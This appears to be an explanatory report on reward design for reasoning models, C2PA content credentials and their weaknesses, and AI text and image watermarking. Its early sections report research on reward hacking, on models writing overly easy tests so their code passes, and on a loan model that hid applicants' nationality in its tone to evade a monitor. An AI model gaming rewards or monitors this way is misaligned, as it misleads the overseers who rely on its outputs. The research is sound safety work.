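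DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project and gave up on them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons from a version of the report: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned grader also leads to *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. A program that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit.

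OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its o1 and o3 reasoning models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says OpenAI is believed to have used graders that score individual reasoning steps as well as checks on the final answer, but this is an inference based partly on the company's earlier research.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the final model easier to follow but slightly less accurate. No program could check the quality of an essay or a conversation, so DeepSeek used learned graders for such tasks. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

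### What answer-only training does to the reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) describes conditions under which rewarding right answers can also improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning on average. Suppose half of a model's attempts are sound, and 90% of the sound attempts and 10% of the unsound ones reach the right answer. Then 90% of the rewarded attempts are sound. On a true-or-false question, where an unsound attempt is right half the time, that share falls to 64%.

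*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports a study in which an AI model graded another model's reasoning on attempts that had all reached the right answer. The reasoning was worse on problems that the model being trained had rarely solved at the start. On examples classed as unlearnable in the study, it stayed poor throughout training. A right answer to a hard problem may therefore be weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a right answer to an easy one.

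A model can also stop showing its reasoning. In one experiment in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), a model had to find the longest increasing sequence in a list of numbers. When researchers rewarded only the answer, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave short answers. It then did worse than the original model at giving the exact sequence.

Several groups have since put a check of the reasoning back into training. *PRIME* (2026) compared a reward for right answers with one that also required the reasoning to be consistent, as judged by another model. The extra check raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 43.2% to 47.1% for one with 14 billion. On AIME 2024, the smaller model improved from 21.0% to 29.6%. Because these gains were in final answers, even a developer who cares only about those has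 some reason to check the steps.

Rewarding steps without checking the answer is riskier. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that step scores can favour solutions that are fluent but wrong. It adjusts the scores of wrong solutions so that a polished one cannot outscore a correct one. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method for code that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. Step rewards can also encourage padding. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) tested small models on only 45 questions. Training on steps alone produced solutions that differed in length from the reference solution by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for training on answers alone.

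### Grading whole proofs

A proof has no final number to compare with a known answer, so a grader has to judge the argument. A model that is good at finding answers can still be bad at proofs. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes an added training stage in which a model received grades for whole proofs and practised repairing its own mistakes. After this stage, its score on a set of difficult proofs rose from 25.2 to 38.1, while its score on problems with a final answer hardly changed.

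Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and often accept invalid ones. They trained a grader on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor gaps, and 0 if fatally flawed. The grader had to list the problems in each proof and predict the mathematicians' score, and it received a higher reward for closer predictions.

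The grader could still give a bad proof the right score and invent the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real, and used its ratings in the grader's reward. The average rating of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. This improvement is partly circular, because the same model's ratings were used both to train the grader and to measure the result.

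The model that wrote the proofs was a poor judge of its own work. When it had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate grader could easily find errors. The researchers changed the reward to

0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

Under this rule, a model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof fails, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

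For the hardest problems, the final model wrote many proofs and ran 64 separate checks on each. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's own checks. Without an expert to grade a proof, the 64 checks would be weaker evidence than 64 independent ones, because the model that wrote the proof also runs every check and could miss the same error each time. Lean's kernel avoids this risk for arguments written in formal language.

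Graders also do worse on unfamiliar material. *Hard2Verify* (2025) is a test built from leading models' solutions to recent, difficult problems, and people spent over 500 hours labeling it. A step grader that scored 78.3 on an older test of finding errors scored 37.3 on this one. Anyone relying on a grader needs to know how it performs on problems as hard as the ones it will be used on.

Graders may also improve without more human step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that labels each step of a solution and then predicts whether the final answer is right. The model is rewarded only for the prediction, but its step labels also improve. This fits a 2022 finding by Uesato and colleagues that a grader trained on answers had learned to judge steps.

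### The safety argument for supervising steps

Some researchers favour process supervision for safety reasons. An outcome measure usually only approximates what people want, and a capable system may learn to raise the measure in ways nobody wants. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction and could learn to push them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action separately, the assistant gets no extra reward when users' preferences later change. Process supervision is also possible where outcomes arrive too late to be useful, as with forecasts decades ahead.

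Lightman and colleagues argued that this safety did not reduce accuracy, because their step grader also found more right answers. They did not know whether that would hold outside mathematics, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that it does not always hold even in mathematics.

Grading every step does not prevent cheating spread over several steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a model write tests for a programming task and then write a program to pass them. The model got separate rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them, but none for writing tests that covered the whole task. Ordinary training rewards an early step for whatever it makes possible later, so the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple, then programs that passed them but did badly on the researchers' hidden tests.

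Their alternative, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), rewards each step only for itself:

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

For the approval, an overseer estimates how useful the step will be later, without seeing what it leads to. The model no longer benefited from writing simple tests, because passing them later added nothing to the reward for writing them. With the same feedback as before, the MONA model earned a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on the hidden tests.

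The approval must not depend on real results. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model then made, and the cheating came back.

A model trained with MONA will struggle to learn any good strategy that its overseers cannot recognise as good. The researchers mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns memorised outputs. Developers who compete on results will be tempted to train on them. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, and they tested it only in small, artificial settings.

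### The limits of written reasoning as a record

Written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer, as Uesato and colleagues cautioned and as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also concludes. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know why a system made a decision about a person, but hardly at all for a proof, where only the validity of the steps counts.

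Another MONA experiment shows how reading the steps can fail. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor read each rewritten application and penalised any reference to nationality.

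With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, but its decisions were better than they could have been without using the applicant's nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. Given two applicants with identical finances, it described them favourably for the Welsh applicant, whom the data marked for acceptance, but wrote of "very little disposable income" for the English applicant, whom the data marked for rejection.

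The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality on each application. The decisions of the model with ordinary training often changed, while the MONA model's did not.

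## Verifying the signed credentials on an image, video or recording

A manifest made under the C2PA standard, unlike a model's written reasoning, is a record separate from the picture, video or sound it describes. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives the standard's current version as 2.4. The standard covers the common image, video and audio formats, live video streams, PDFs and office documents.

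### What a manifest contains

A C2PA manifest has three parts, according to C2PA's (2025) reply to common criticisms of the standard. *Assertions* are separate statements about the file, such as that a camera created it or that someone cropped it. The *claim* lists the assertions with a hash of each one, and the *claim signature* is a digital signature over the claim. If someone rewrites an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and changing the claim to match makes the signature invalid.

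The signer vouches for only some of the assertions in a credential. Version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2025) divides them into "created" assertions, which count as the signer's own, and "gathered" assertions, which come from elsewhere, such as a typed caption. The signer is the camera or program, so a signature on a photograph normally identifies the equipment and not the photographer.

When someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a new manifest and keeps the old one as the record of an *ingredient*. An ingredient can be an earlier version of the file, a part of it (such as one clip in a longer video), or an input (such as the prompt given to an AI generator). A file that has been edited many times can therefore contain a series of manifests, each with its own signature.

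### A check from start to finish

Suppose the editor opens the signed photograph of a flooded station in a *validator*, a program that reads and checks manifests. The validator first has to find the manifest, though finding one establishes only that somebody wrote it. The manifest is usually inside the file, but it can also be in a separate file or at a web address. If it is missing, a *soft binding* may lead to a stored copy. A soft binding is either a watermark or a fingerprint, which is a value computed from how the picture looks and not from its exact bits. Fingerprints match only approximately, so C2PA recommends that a person review any manifest found this way.

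Next, the validator checks the claim signature with the public key in the signer's certificate. If the signature is valid, nobody has changed the claim since the key holder signed it. The check would still pass if the statements were already false when the claim was signed.

The validator then tests the certificate by following the chain of issuers upwards until it reaches one on its trust list. C2PA planned to freeze its interim list for early users on January 1, 2026, in favour of an official list with stricter rules for issuers. Users can also add signers they know personally. The validator should also check whether the certificate has expired or the issuer has revoked it. A pass shows that a listed issuer vouched for the signer, who may still be careless or dishonest.

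The guide's terms for the results are easy to misread. A credential is "valid" if it is intact, even if the signer is unknown, and "trusted" only if the signer is on C2PA's list. A forger can therefore use a home-made certificate to produce a valid credential, but not a trusted one. The editor's photograph would also be rated valid rather than trusted, perhaps only because its signer has never applied for a listed certificate. The list held only 26 certificates when the software engineer Sean Goedecke looked.

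The validator also computes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. C2PA calls this hash a *hard binding* because it fits only one exact file. The calculation skips some parts of the file, called *exclusion ranges*. The manifest is usually inside the file and has to be skipped because it cannot contain a hash of itself. The standard also lets the signer exclude other parts, such as location data that a photographer might want to remove later. A match shows that the covered bytes are unchanged, while a mismatch could come from a forger's edits or from a website saving a smaller copy.

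Finally, the editor reads the statements and the edit history. If every earlier test has passed, the signer attached these statements to the file, but they may still be false or incomplete, and the scene may have been staged.

Under version 2.3, the signer vouches for a location only if it puts that location in one of its created assertions. Many cameras write coordinates into a file's ordinary metadata, outside the manifest. The signer does not vouch for those coordinates, even if the hard binding covers them.

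### Timestamps, device security and conformance

Certificates expire, so a validator needs to know whether the signature was made before the certificate expired. The signing program can send a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, a service that adds the current time and signs the result. This *timestamp* shows that the signature existed by that time. Without one, a manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires. A camera with no internet connection cannot get a timestamp when it takes the picture, but software can add one later if the certificate is still valid.

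C2PA also sets security levels for devices and programs that sign credentials. The levels reflect how well a product protects its secret key and the data it is about to sign. The certificate issuer examines the product's design and current condition, then records the level in the certificate.

A conformance program, launched on June 4, 2025, assesses signing products, validators and certificate issuers. By May 14, 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and over 120 more companies had expressed interest. The guide warns buyers of a queue. Other products can still use the standard and declare for themselves that they meet it.

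A device with good security can still sign a false picture if someone supplies one. According to Goedecke, Neal Krawetz, a prominent critic of C2PA, argues that a camera development kit makes it easy to have a camera process supplied data as if it had captured a real scene. Schonauer (2026), in *State of the Art*, mentions a proposal from the Swiss university ETH Zurich to sign images inside the sensor chip at the moment of capture. That would make it harder to insert data between the sensor and the signature, though a photograph of a false picture on a monitor would still get a valid signature.

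### The Nikon Z6 III

The Nikon Z6 III shows how a false picture can pass almost every verification step. On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware that added C2PA signing to the camera, as part of a service mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), the signing feature was still officially in beta.

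A week later, Nikon Rumors published Adam Horshack's account of the flaw in *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025). The camera's multiple-exposure mode blends several shots into one picture, and the photographer can choose an existing raw file on the memory card as the first shot. Horshack supplied a raw file from another Z6 III that had no C2PA certificate, and the camera signed the result. Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service.

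The first demonstration used a photograph of a screenshot. For the later picture of the pug, Horshack took a raw file from his second camera and replaced its image data with the AI-generated image data. The signed result was an exact digital copy of the AI image, without the blur or glare that might give away a photographed screen.

This file would pass every early step of a C2PA check. It had a manifest, a valid signature made with the camera's real key, and a certificate from Nikon's own service. The hash matched because the camera computed it from the finished picture. Only a revocation check could expose the file, and only after Nikon had revoked the certificate.

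Nikon announced the revocation in emails to users shortly before September 22. PetaPixel quotes the company as saying that credentials already attached to pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance, so honest photographers lost that proof too. On September 21, Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source verification tool, to make it check for revocation by default.

Many months later, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested a Nikon-signed AI image in two validators for *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, and the tools still disagreed. Adobe's Inspect tool marked the signature as valid, while Verifieddit marked it as invalid. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

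Golaszewski and colleagues say that the certificates were revoked in November 2025 and that they ran their test more than six months later. These claims cannot both be right, because their summary is dated April 23, 2026, less than six months after November began. A September revocation fits better, since PetaPixel reported on September 22 that Horshack's images already failed when he forced a revocation check.

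### The security analysis of April 2026

The test of the Nikon image was part of a much wider study by Krawetz, a researcher from the US National Security Agency, and a team mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They analysed version 2.2 with formal methods, using mathematical models to look for ways an attacker could get round the protocol. They also tested validators and examined the conformance program. Their summary extends the criticism to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

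Revocation is the most serious problem, because a stolen key or a deceived camera can produce any number of false files. Golaszewski and colleagues report that the standard makes checking whether a certificate has been revoked optional, and allows only one method, asking the issuer about that particular certificate. The check was made optional for privacy, but the researchers argue that published lists of all revoked certificates, which the standard forbids, would protect privacy better.

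Under version 2.3, one condition for a valid manifest is that the validator has not rejected its certificate as revoked. A revoked certificate can therefore pass if the validator never checks its status. C2PA recommends that the signing program fetch the certificate's status and store it in the manifest, which helps if the issuer has already revoked the certificate. The stored status would not have exposed the pug image, because Nikon revoked the certificate only after the camera had signed the image.

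The signer's signature does not cover the timestamp, so an attacker can remove the timestamp and attach a new one to the same signature. An honest timestamp authority stamps only the current time, so a replacement from one would be later than the original. An attacker could still use it to make a picture of last year's flood look recent. Golaszewski and colleagues altered the timestamp on an image, and a validator displayed the new date without warning. They recommend also recording the time in a signed assertion.

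The team also changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, a phone that had passed the conformance program. The phone puts coordinates in an exclusion range, which the hash doesn't cover, so the hash still matched and the validator Proofmode Verify displayed the false location. Under C2PA's rules, the signer had not vouched for those coordinates, but most readers would assume that a valid signature protects the location shown beside it.

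Credentials can also fail without an attack. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so some credentials may not last as long as the records they are attached to. A failed check is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the validator reports which test failed.

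Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. They describe the underlying cryptography as well tested, and their results do not show that anyone can forge a signature or change covered pixels unnoticed. Their warning applies most strongly to people who see only a green tick. An editor who forces a revocation check and ignores unsigned locations can still learn a good deal from a credential.

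### C2PA's position and later changes

C2PA published its reply to criticisms in September 2025, seven months before this analysis, so the reply addresses only some of the points. C2PA defends the certificate system on the grounds that web browsers and signed PDFs have used it for decades. It also argues that a timestamp, combined with a stored record of the certificate's status, can keep a signature valid long term. This reasonably answers the problem of expiry if signers add both. C2PA's news page listed no reply to Golaszewski and colleagues through the end of July 2026.

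The two sides disagree most about the conformance program. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, credits the program in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* with making products behave consistently and predictably. Golaszewski and colleagues found that approved validators contradicted each other, sometimes on whether AI had made an image. They report that approval rests largely on what companies say about their own products, with no inspection of the source code, and that the program sets no security requirements for validators.

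According to Golaszewski and colleagues, Google adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 of its standard. For example, they had blamed contradictory results partly on manifests that did not record which version of the standard they followed. Version 2.3 lets a manifest record this, but the field is optional and validators may ignore it. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the team's remaining concerns.

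Validators also have software bugs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48437* (2026), an August notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a certificate-checking flaw in Adobe's C2PA library that could let an attacker bypass a security feature. It rates the flaw as medium severity and lists versions before 0.90.6 as vulnerable. An out-of-date validator can therefore give a wrong result even if the credential system is sound.

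### Files that arrive without credentials

Most of the time an editor will have no manifest to check. C2PA acknowledges that its design prevents undetected changes to a manifest but not its complete removal. Taking a screenshot, or exporting the file through a program that discards metadata, produces a copy without the manifest. C2PA also said in its 2025 reply that social media platforms commonly remove or damage credentials when they make resized copies for display.

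Support for signed credentials is growing unevenly. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, the Japanese technology columnist 小寺 (2026) describes that support from camera to broadcast. Sony's PXW-Z300, released in 2025, was the first camcorder to sign video, and the company has since added video signing to some of its mirrorless and cinema cameras. Broadcasters now receive more photographs with credentials. Adobe Premiere can handle signed video, but specialised news-editing programs cannot, and a station's video servers and encoders would also need to support the C2PA standard. One of the tasks 小寺 lists for broadcasters is measuring how many credentials survive a newsroom's own workflow.

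The forensic examiner Epstein writes in *C2PA and media authentication* that AI generators are the most common users of credentials today. An intact credential may therefore show that a machine made the picture. If someone removes the credential, the picture looks like any other unsigned file, so a missing credential is not evidence that a person took the photograph.

C2PA's guide lists LinkedIn and YouTube among the platforms that show credentials to their users, and TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July 2026. A platform can display credentials without preserving them through every edit and upload. PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) explained that a video could get YouTube's "captured with a camera" label only if every tool used on it supported version 2.1 or later of the C2PA standard and no edit broke the provenance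 record.

C2PA has given inconsistent advice on missing credentials. In its explainer, it warns against drawing any conclusion from their absence alone, but in the 2026 guide it advises readers to treat such content cautiously. How much a missing credential matters depends on the source. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of genuine photographs from the public and all fakes arrive unsigned. A missing credential then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, in favour of a fake, which is almost no evidence. If a picture agency signs everything and only 2% of its photographs lose their credentials on the way, the ratio for an unsigned picture bearing the agency's name is 1 / 0.02 = 50. An editor who knows a source's habits can make a similar rough estimate.

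The British government is trying to establish such a habit. On October 6, 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced that officials would attach credentials to some of the government's digital content in a trial lasting a few weeks. The public could then check who made an item, whether AI was involved and whether it came from an official channel. As long as only some official content has credentials, a missing credential doesn't show that a supposed government video is fake.

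According to the announcement, people can also check that nobody has changed the content "in a misleading way". A validator can report that the bytes match and list the recorded edits, but a person has to judge whether a crop is misleading. The government recommends checking with Adobe's Inspect, which accepted the Nikon-signed AI image in Golaszewski and colleagues' test. Adobe may have improved the tool since then, but the trial would test the system better if officials also explained how to tell whether a validator checks for revocation.

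### What credentials reveal about people

Credentials that help an editor trace a picture can also help others trace the person who made it. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, quotes a report by the human rights group WITNESS. The report describes an imaginary documentary filmmaker whose editing software asked for her name and email address during installation. By default, the software adds her account details to the credentials of every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. When she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, its credentials include her name.

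A file can identify someone even if it doesn't name them. WITNESS points out that a government could collect the times, places and device identifiers in a photographer's published work and map months of movements, even if no single file was sensitive. A state could also require journalists to register their identity before their work could carry verified credentials, without any change to the standard. Checking a file can also create a record of who checked it. WITNESS generally supports rules on AI transparency, including those in the EU, and wants these risks dealt with as the rules take effect.

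C2PA has taken some steps to limit the personal information that credentials reveal. Version 2.0 removed identified people from the core standard, so including a name now requires a separate extension. Software that handles a file later can also delete some assertions from an earlier manifest, but it must record what kind of information it removed and may not delete the list of actions or the hard binding. These protections depend on sensible default settings and on users knowing what their files contain.

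Using a pseudonym may not be enough to prevent tracing either. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) considers a whistleblower who signs recordings with a credential issued by an employer and wants to be untraceable, even by the employer. He explains how both the issuer and the people who verify files can track a signing credential.

The filmmaker could delete the whole manifest before sending her clip, but the press freedom organisation would then have only the footage to judge. Deleting it might still not protect her if her software had stored a copy online, because someone could use the clip's watermark or fingerprint to find that copy.

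## Testing for a watermark in text and images

A watermark in a photograph's pixels can remain after someone deletes the signed manifest, because deleting the manifest doesn't change the pixels. Like a credential, the watermark is evidence of origin, but a tester reads it from the file itself. A watermark in the picture of the flooded station would suggest that a particular company's AI tools had made or altered it.

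*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes testing for a watermark from detecting AI-generated content in general. A general detector may correctly identify a picture as AI-generated without indicating which system made it. A watermark test measures how unlikely a pattern would be if nobody had put it there, unlike a signature check, which a file either passes or fails.

### Counting green words

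Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark is a pattern in these picks. For simplicity, the examples below treat each token as a word.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest method. Before the model picks each word, software uses a key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary, seemingly at random, into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed fraction of the vocabulary, written γ, and the model picks green words more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the key can later recreate the lists and count the green words in a text, without access to the model.

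Banning red words would make the watermark very easy to detect but would spoil the text, for example if "Obama" were red after "Barack". Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore add a constant to the model's score for each green word before turning the scores into probabilities. With a constant of 2, every green word becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to the red ones. If the only candidates were one green word and one red word, equally likely before, the green one now has an 88% chance. If a red word had a 99.9% chance before, the model still picks it at least about 99.3% of the time.

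A writer who knows nothing about the key will use green words at the rate γ, so a text of T words should contain about γT of them. If each word is like an independent draw, the standard deviation of that count is √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The test asks how many standard deviations the actual count, G, lies above the expected one:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose γ is 0.25 and a 200-word text contains 90 green words. Chance would give about 50, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so z ≈ 6.5. A 20-word text with nine green words has the same proportion, but chance would give five, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so z is only about 2.1. At this proportion, a text needs 75 words to reach a z of 4.

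Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a z-score threshold of 4, which in theory gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. A group of universities that tested a million human-written essays would still expect to wrongly flag about 30.

The theory is less accurate for short texts. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes the z-test as an approximation meant for large samples, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that it can produce more false positives than expected. In the 20-word example, the approximation gives a 1.9% chance of nine or more green words, but the exact chance is 4.1%.

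Repetition can also skew the test's result. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name 30 times gets 30 green words from one coincidence. Counting each repeated phrase only once avoids this.

In a trial with about 500 machine-written passages of 200 tokens each, the test caught 98.4% at the threshold of 4. Dividing that by the theoretical false-positive rate gives a likelihood ratio of about 33,000, compared with 18 for the hypothetical photograph detector described earlier. Most of the missed passages had low *entropy*, which means the model had few plausible words to choose from at each step. Often the model was reproducing human text it had memorised.

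### SynthID-Text's tournaments

Favouring green words changes how often a model uses each word, which can make its writing worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that avoids this on average. It picks each word through a knockout tournament among candidate words.

Software combines the key with the last four tokens to give every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout contest. These scores look like coin flips to anyone without the key. The software then draws candidate words from the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may enter many times, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the word with the higher score for that round advances, and the software breaks ties at random. The last word left becomes the next word of the text.

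Suppose a model is finishing the sentence "The weather today was cold and…" and gives "overcast" a 70% chance and "grey" 30%. In a one-match tournament, the scores affect the result as follows.

| Scores from the key | How often this happens | Chance of "overcast" |
|---|---|---|
| Both words have the same score | 1/2 | 70% |
| "Overcast" has 1, "grey" has 0 | 1/4 | 91% |
| "Overcast" has 0, "grey" has 1 | 1/4 | 49% |

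In the second row, "overcast" loses only if both candidates are "grey", which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. In the third, it wins only if both candidates are "overcast", which has a probability of 49%. Averaged over all the rows, "overcast" still wins exactly 70% of the time. But the winning word has a score of 1 about 60% of the time, compared with half the time for a word picked without the key, and this difference is the watermark.

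The balance depends on having two candidates in each match. With three, the average for "overcast" would fall to about 68%. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches for users who want a stronger watermark and will accept some loss of quality.

Their experiments generally used 30 rounds, which would require about a billion candidates for every word if all the matches were held. Software can get the same effect by reshaping the model's probabilities once per round, as *TextSeal* (2026) describes. To look for the mark, a tester averages the scores of all the words over all the rounds. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text should average more. *TextSeal* converts this average into a z-score, which can then be used as in the green-word test.

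According to *MirrorMark* (2026), an earlier method by computer scientist Scott Aaronson always picks the same word for a given prompt and key. SynthID-Text keeps some randomness, so its answers vary more, but still less than unmarked ones, because the same four preceding tokens always produce the same scores. The average of 70% holds over many different contexts, not for a single repeated context.

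Google tested whether readers noticed any difference by watermarking its Gemini chatbot's answers to a random share of questions. Across about 20 million answers, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates for watermarked and unwatermarked answers differed by no more than 0.02%, which was not statistically significant. People who compared the two kinds of answers side by side for 3,000 questions had no significant preference either.

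### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text, to comply with the EU's AI Act. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text. A key and the preceding few words determine word choices that would otherwise depend on an arbitrary random number. The watermark adds no hidden characters and contains nothing that identifies the user.

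Anthropic has since added the watermark to older models too. Its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors, Opus 3, and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models from version 4.5 onwards. In six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. Text that a model wrote before it got the watermark is unmarked.

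Most people cannot test for the watermark because the detector is in private preview. It is open to groups such as regulators, police, news and educational organisations, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some companies that have to check their own output. Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that AI companies tightly control their keys and detectors. A university could therefore apply for access and test a student's essay, but the student might be unable to repeat the test.

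The watermark is strongest in long passages where many words would do equally well. Short passages contain too few word choices to carry a strong mark. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the key cannot influence the choice. Code is similar because changing one term may stop a program from working, although comments leave more freedom.

Light editing by an AI model leaves little evidence of a watermark because the writer's own words dilute it. Suppose γ is 0.25 in the green-word test, and a model replaces 40 words in a 1,000-word article, picking green words 70% of the time. The article will then have about 268 green words, 28 from the model and 240 from the writer. Chance would give 250, so z is only 1.3. The 40 words alone would give a z of 6.6, but the tester doesn't know which ones they are.

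Translation has the opposite effect, because Claude chooses every word. A person can research and write an article in Polish, have Claude translate it into English, and end up with a fully marked text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could put an AI mark on them. For a tidied draft, the likelihood depends on how much Claude rewrites.

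A detected mark is evidence that Claude was involved in producing a text, but Anthropic acknowledges that the test cannot show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. The test also cannot show that a person wrote an unmarked text, or detect the mark of another company's model, which would have a different key.

Anthropic gives no error rates in its explanation, and Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* notes that the company has not published its exact scoring thresholds. Without those figures, someone who receives a positive result cannot calculate its likelihood ratio.

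### SynthID in images

A picture has no sequence of word choices, so Google adds the watermark after the image has been generated. A program called an encoder makes changes too slight to see, and a matching decoder looks for them later. Gowal and colleagues chose this design because it works with any image generator. The mark can also carry a short code, which lets Google adapt the mark to different models and users.

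SynthID had marked over ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. In May 2026, Google put the total at more than 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*).

Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O, a version for outside partners, with other watermarking methods. They set every detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would produce 1,000 false alarms in a million unmarked images. They then altered the marked images in various ways and measured how often each detector failed to detect the watermark. On average, SynthID-O missed the fewest watermarks, and its own watermark was the least visible. Google ran this comparison itself and chose alterations that represent everyday changes such as compression. The result is therefore good evidence that the watermark survives ordinary sharing,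 but weaker evidence that it survives deliberate attacks.

The system can miss small edits to images, as it can with text. When Google began marking photographs edited with one of its AI tools, it cautioned in *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that some edits might be too small to label, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background.

Other companies adopted SynthID in 2026, including OpenAI, the chip company Nvidia, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs (InfoQ, 2026). OpenAI started with images in May and added audio in July, according to updates to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). In October, it announced that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU. OpenAI uses SynthID alongside C2PA credentials because a credential can hold more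 information, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

Image marks are much easier to check than Claude's text mark. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can use Gemini, Search or Chrome to check whether Google's AI made or altered a picture. OpenAI also has a public tool, but the European Broadcasting Union notes that it cannot yet check videos made with OpenAI's tools. The tool looks only for signals from OpenAI's products, and when it finds none, it gives no conclusion about the image's origin. An editor who tries only one company's checker could easily miss another company's mark.

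### Whether a watermark can be impossible to remove

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a watermark as *strong* if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. A *weak* watermark only has to survive a specified range of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions, even if the attacker doesn't know the key or the method.

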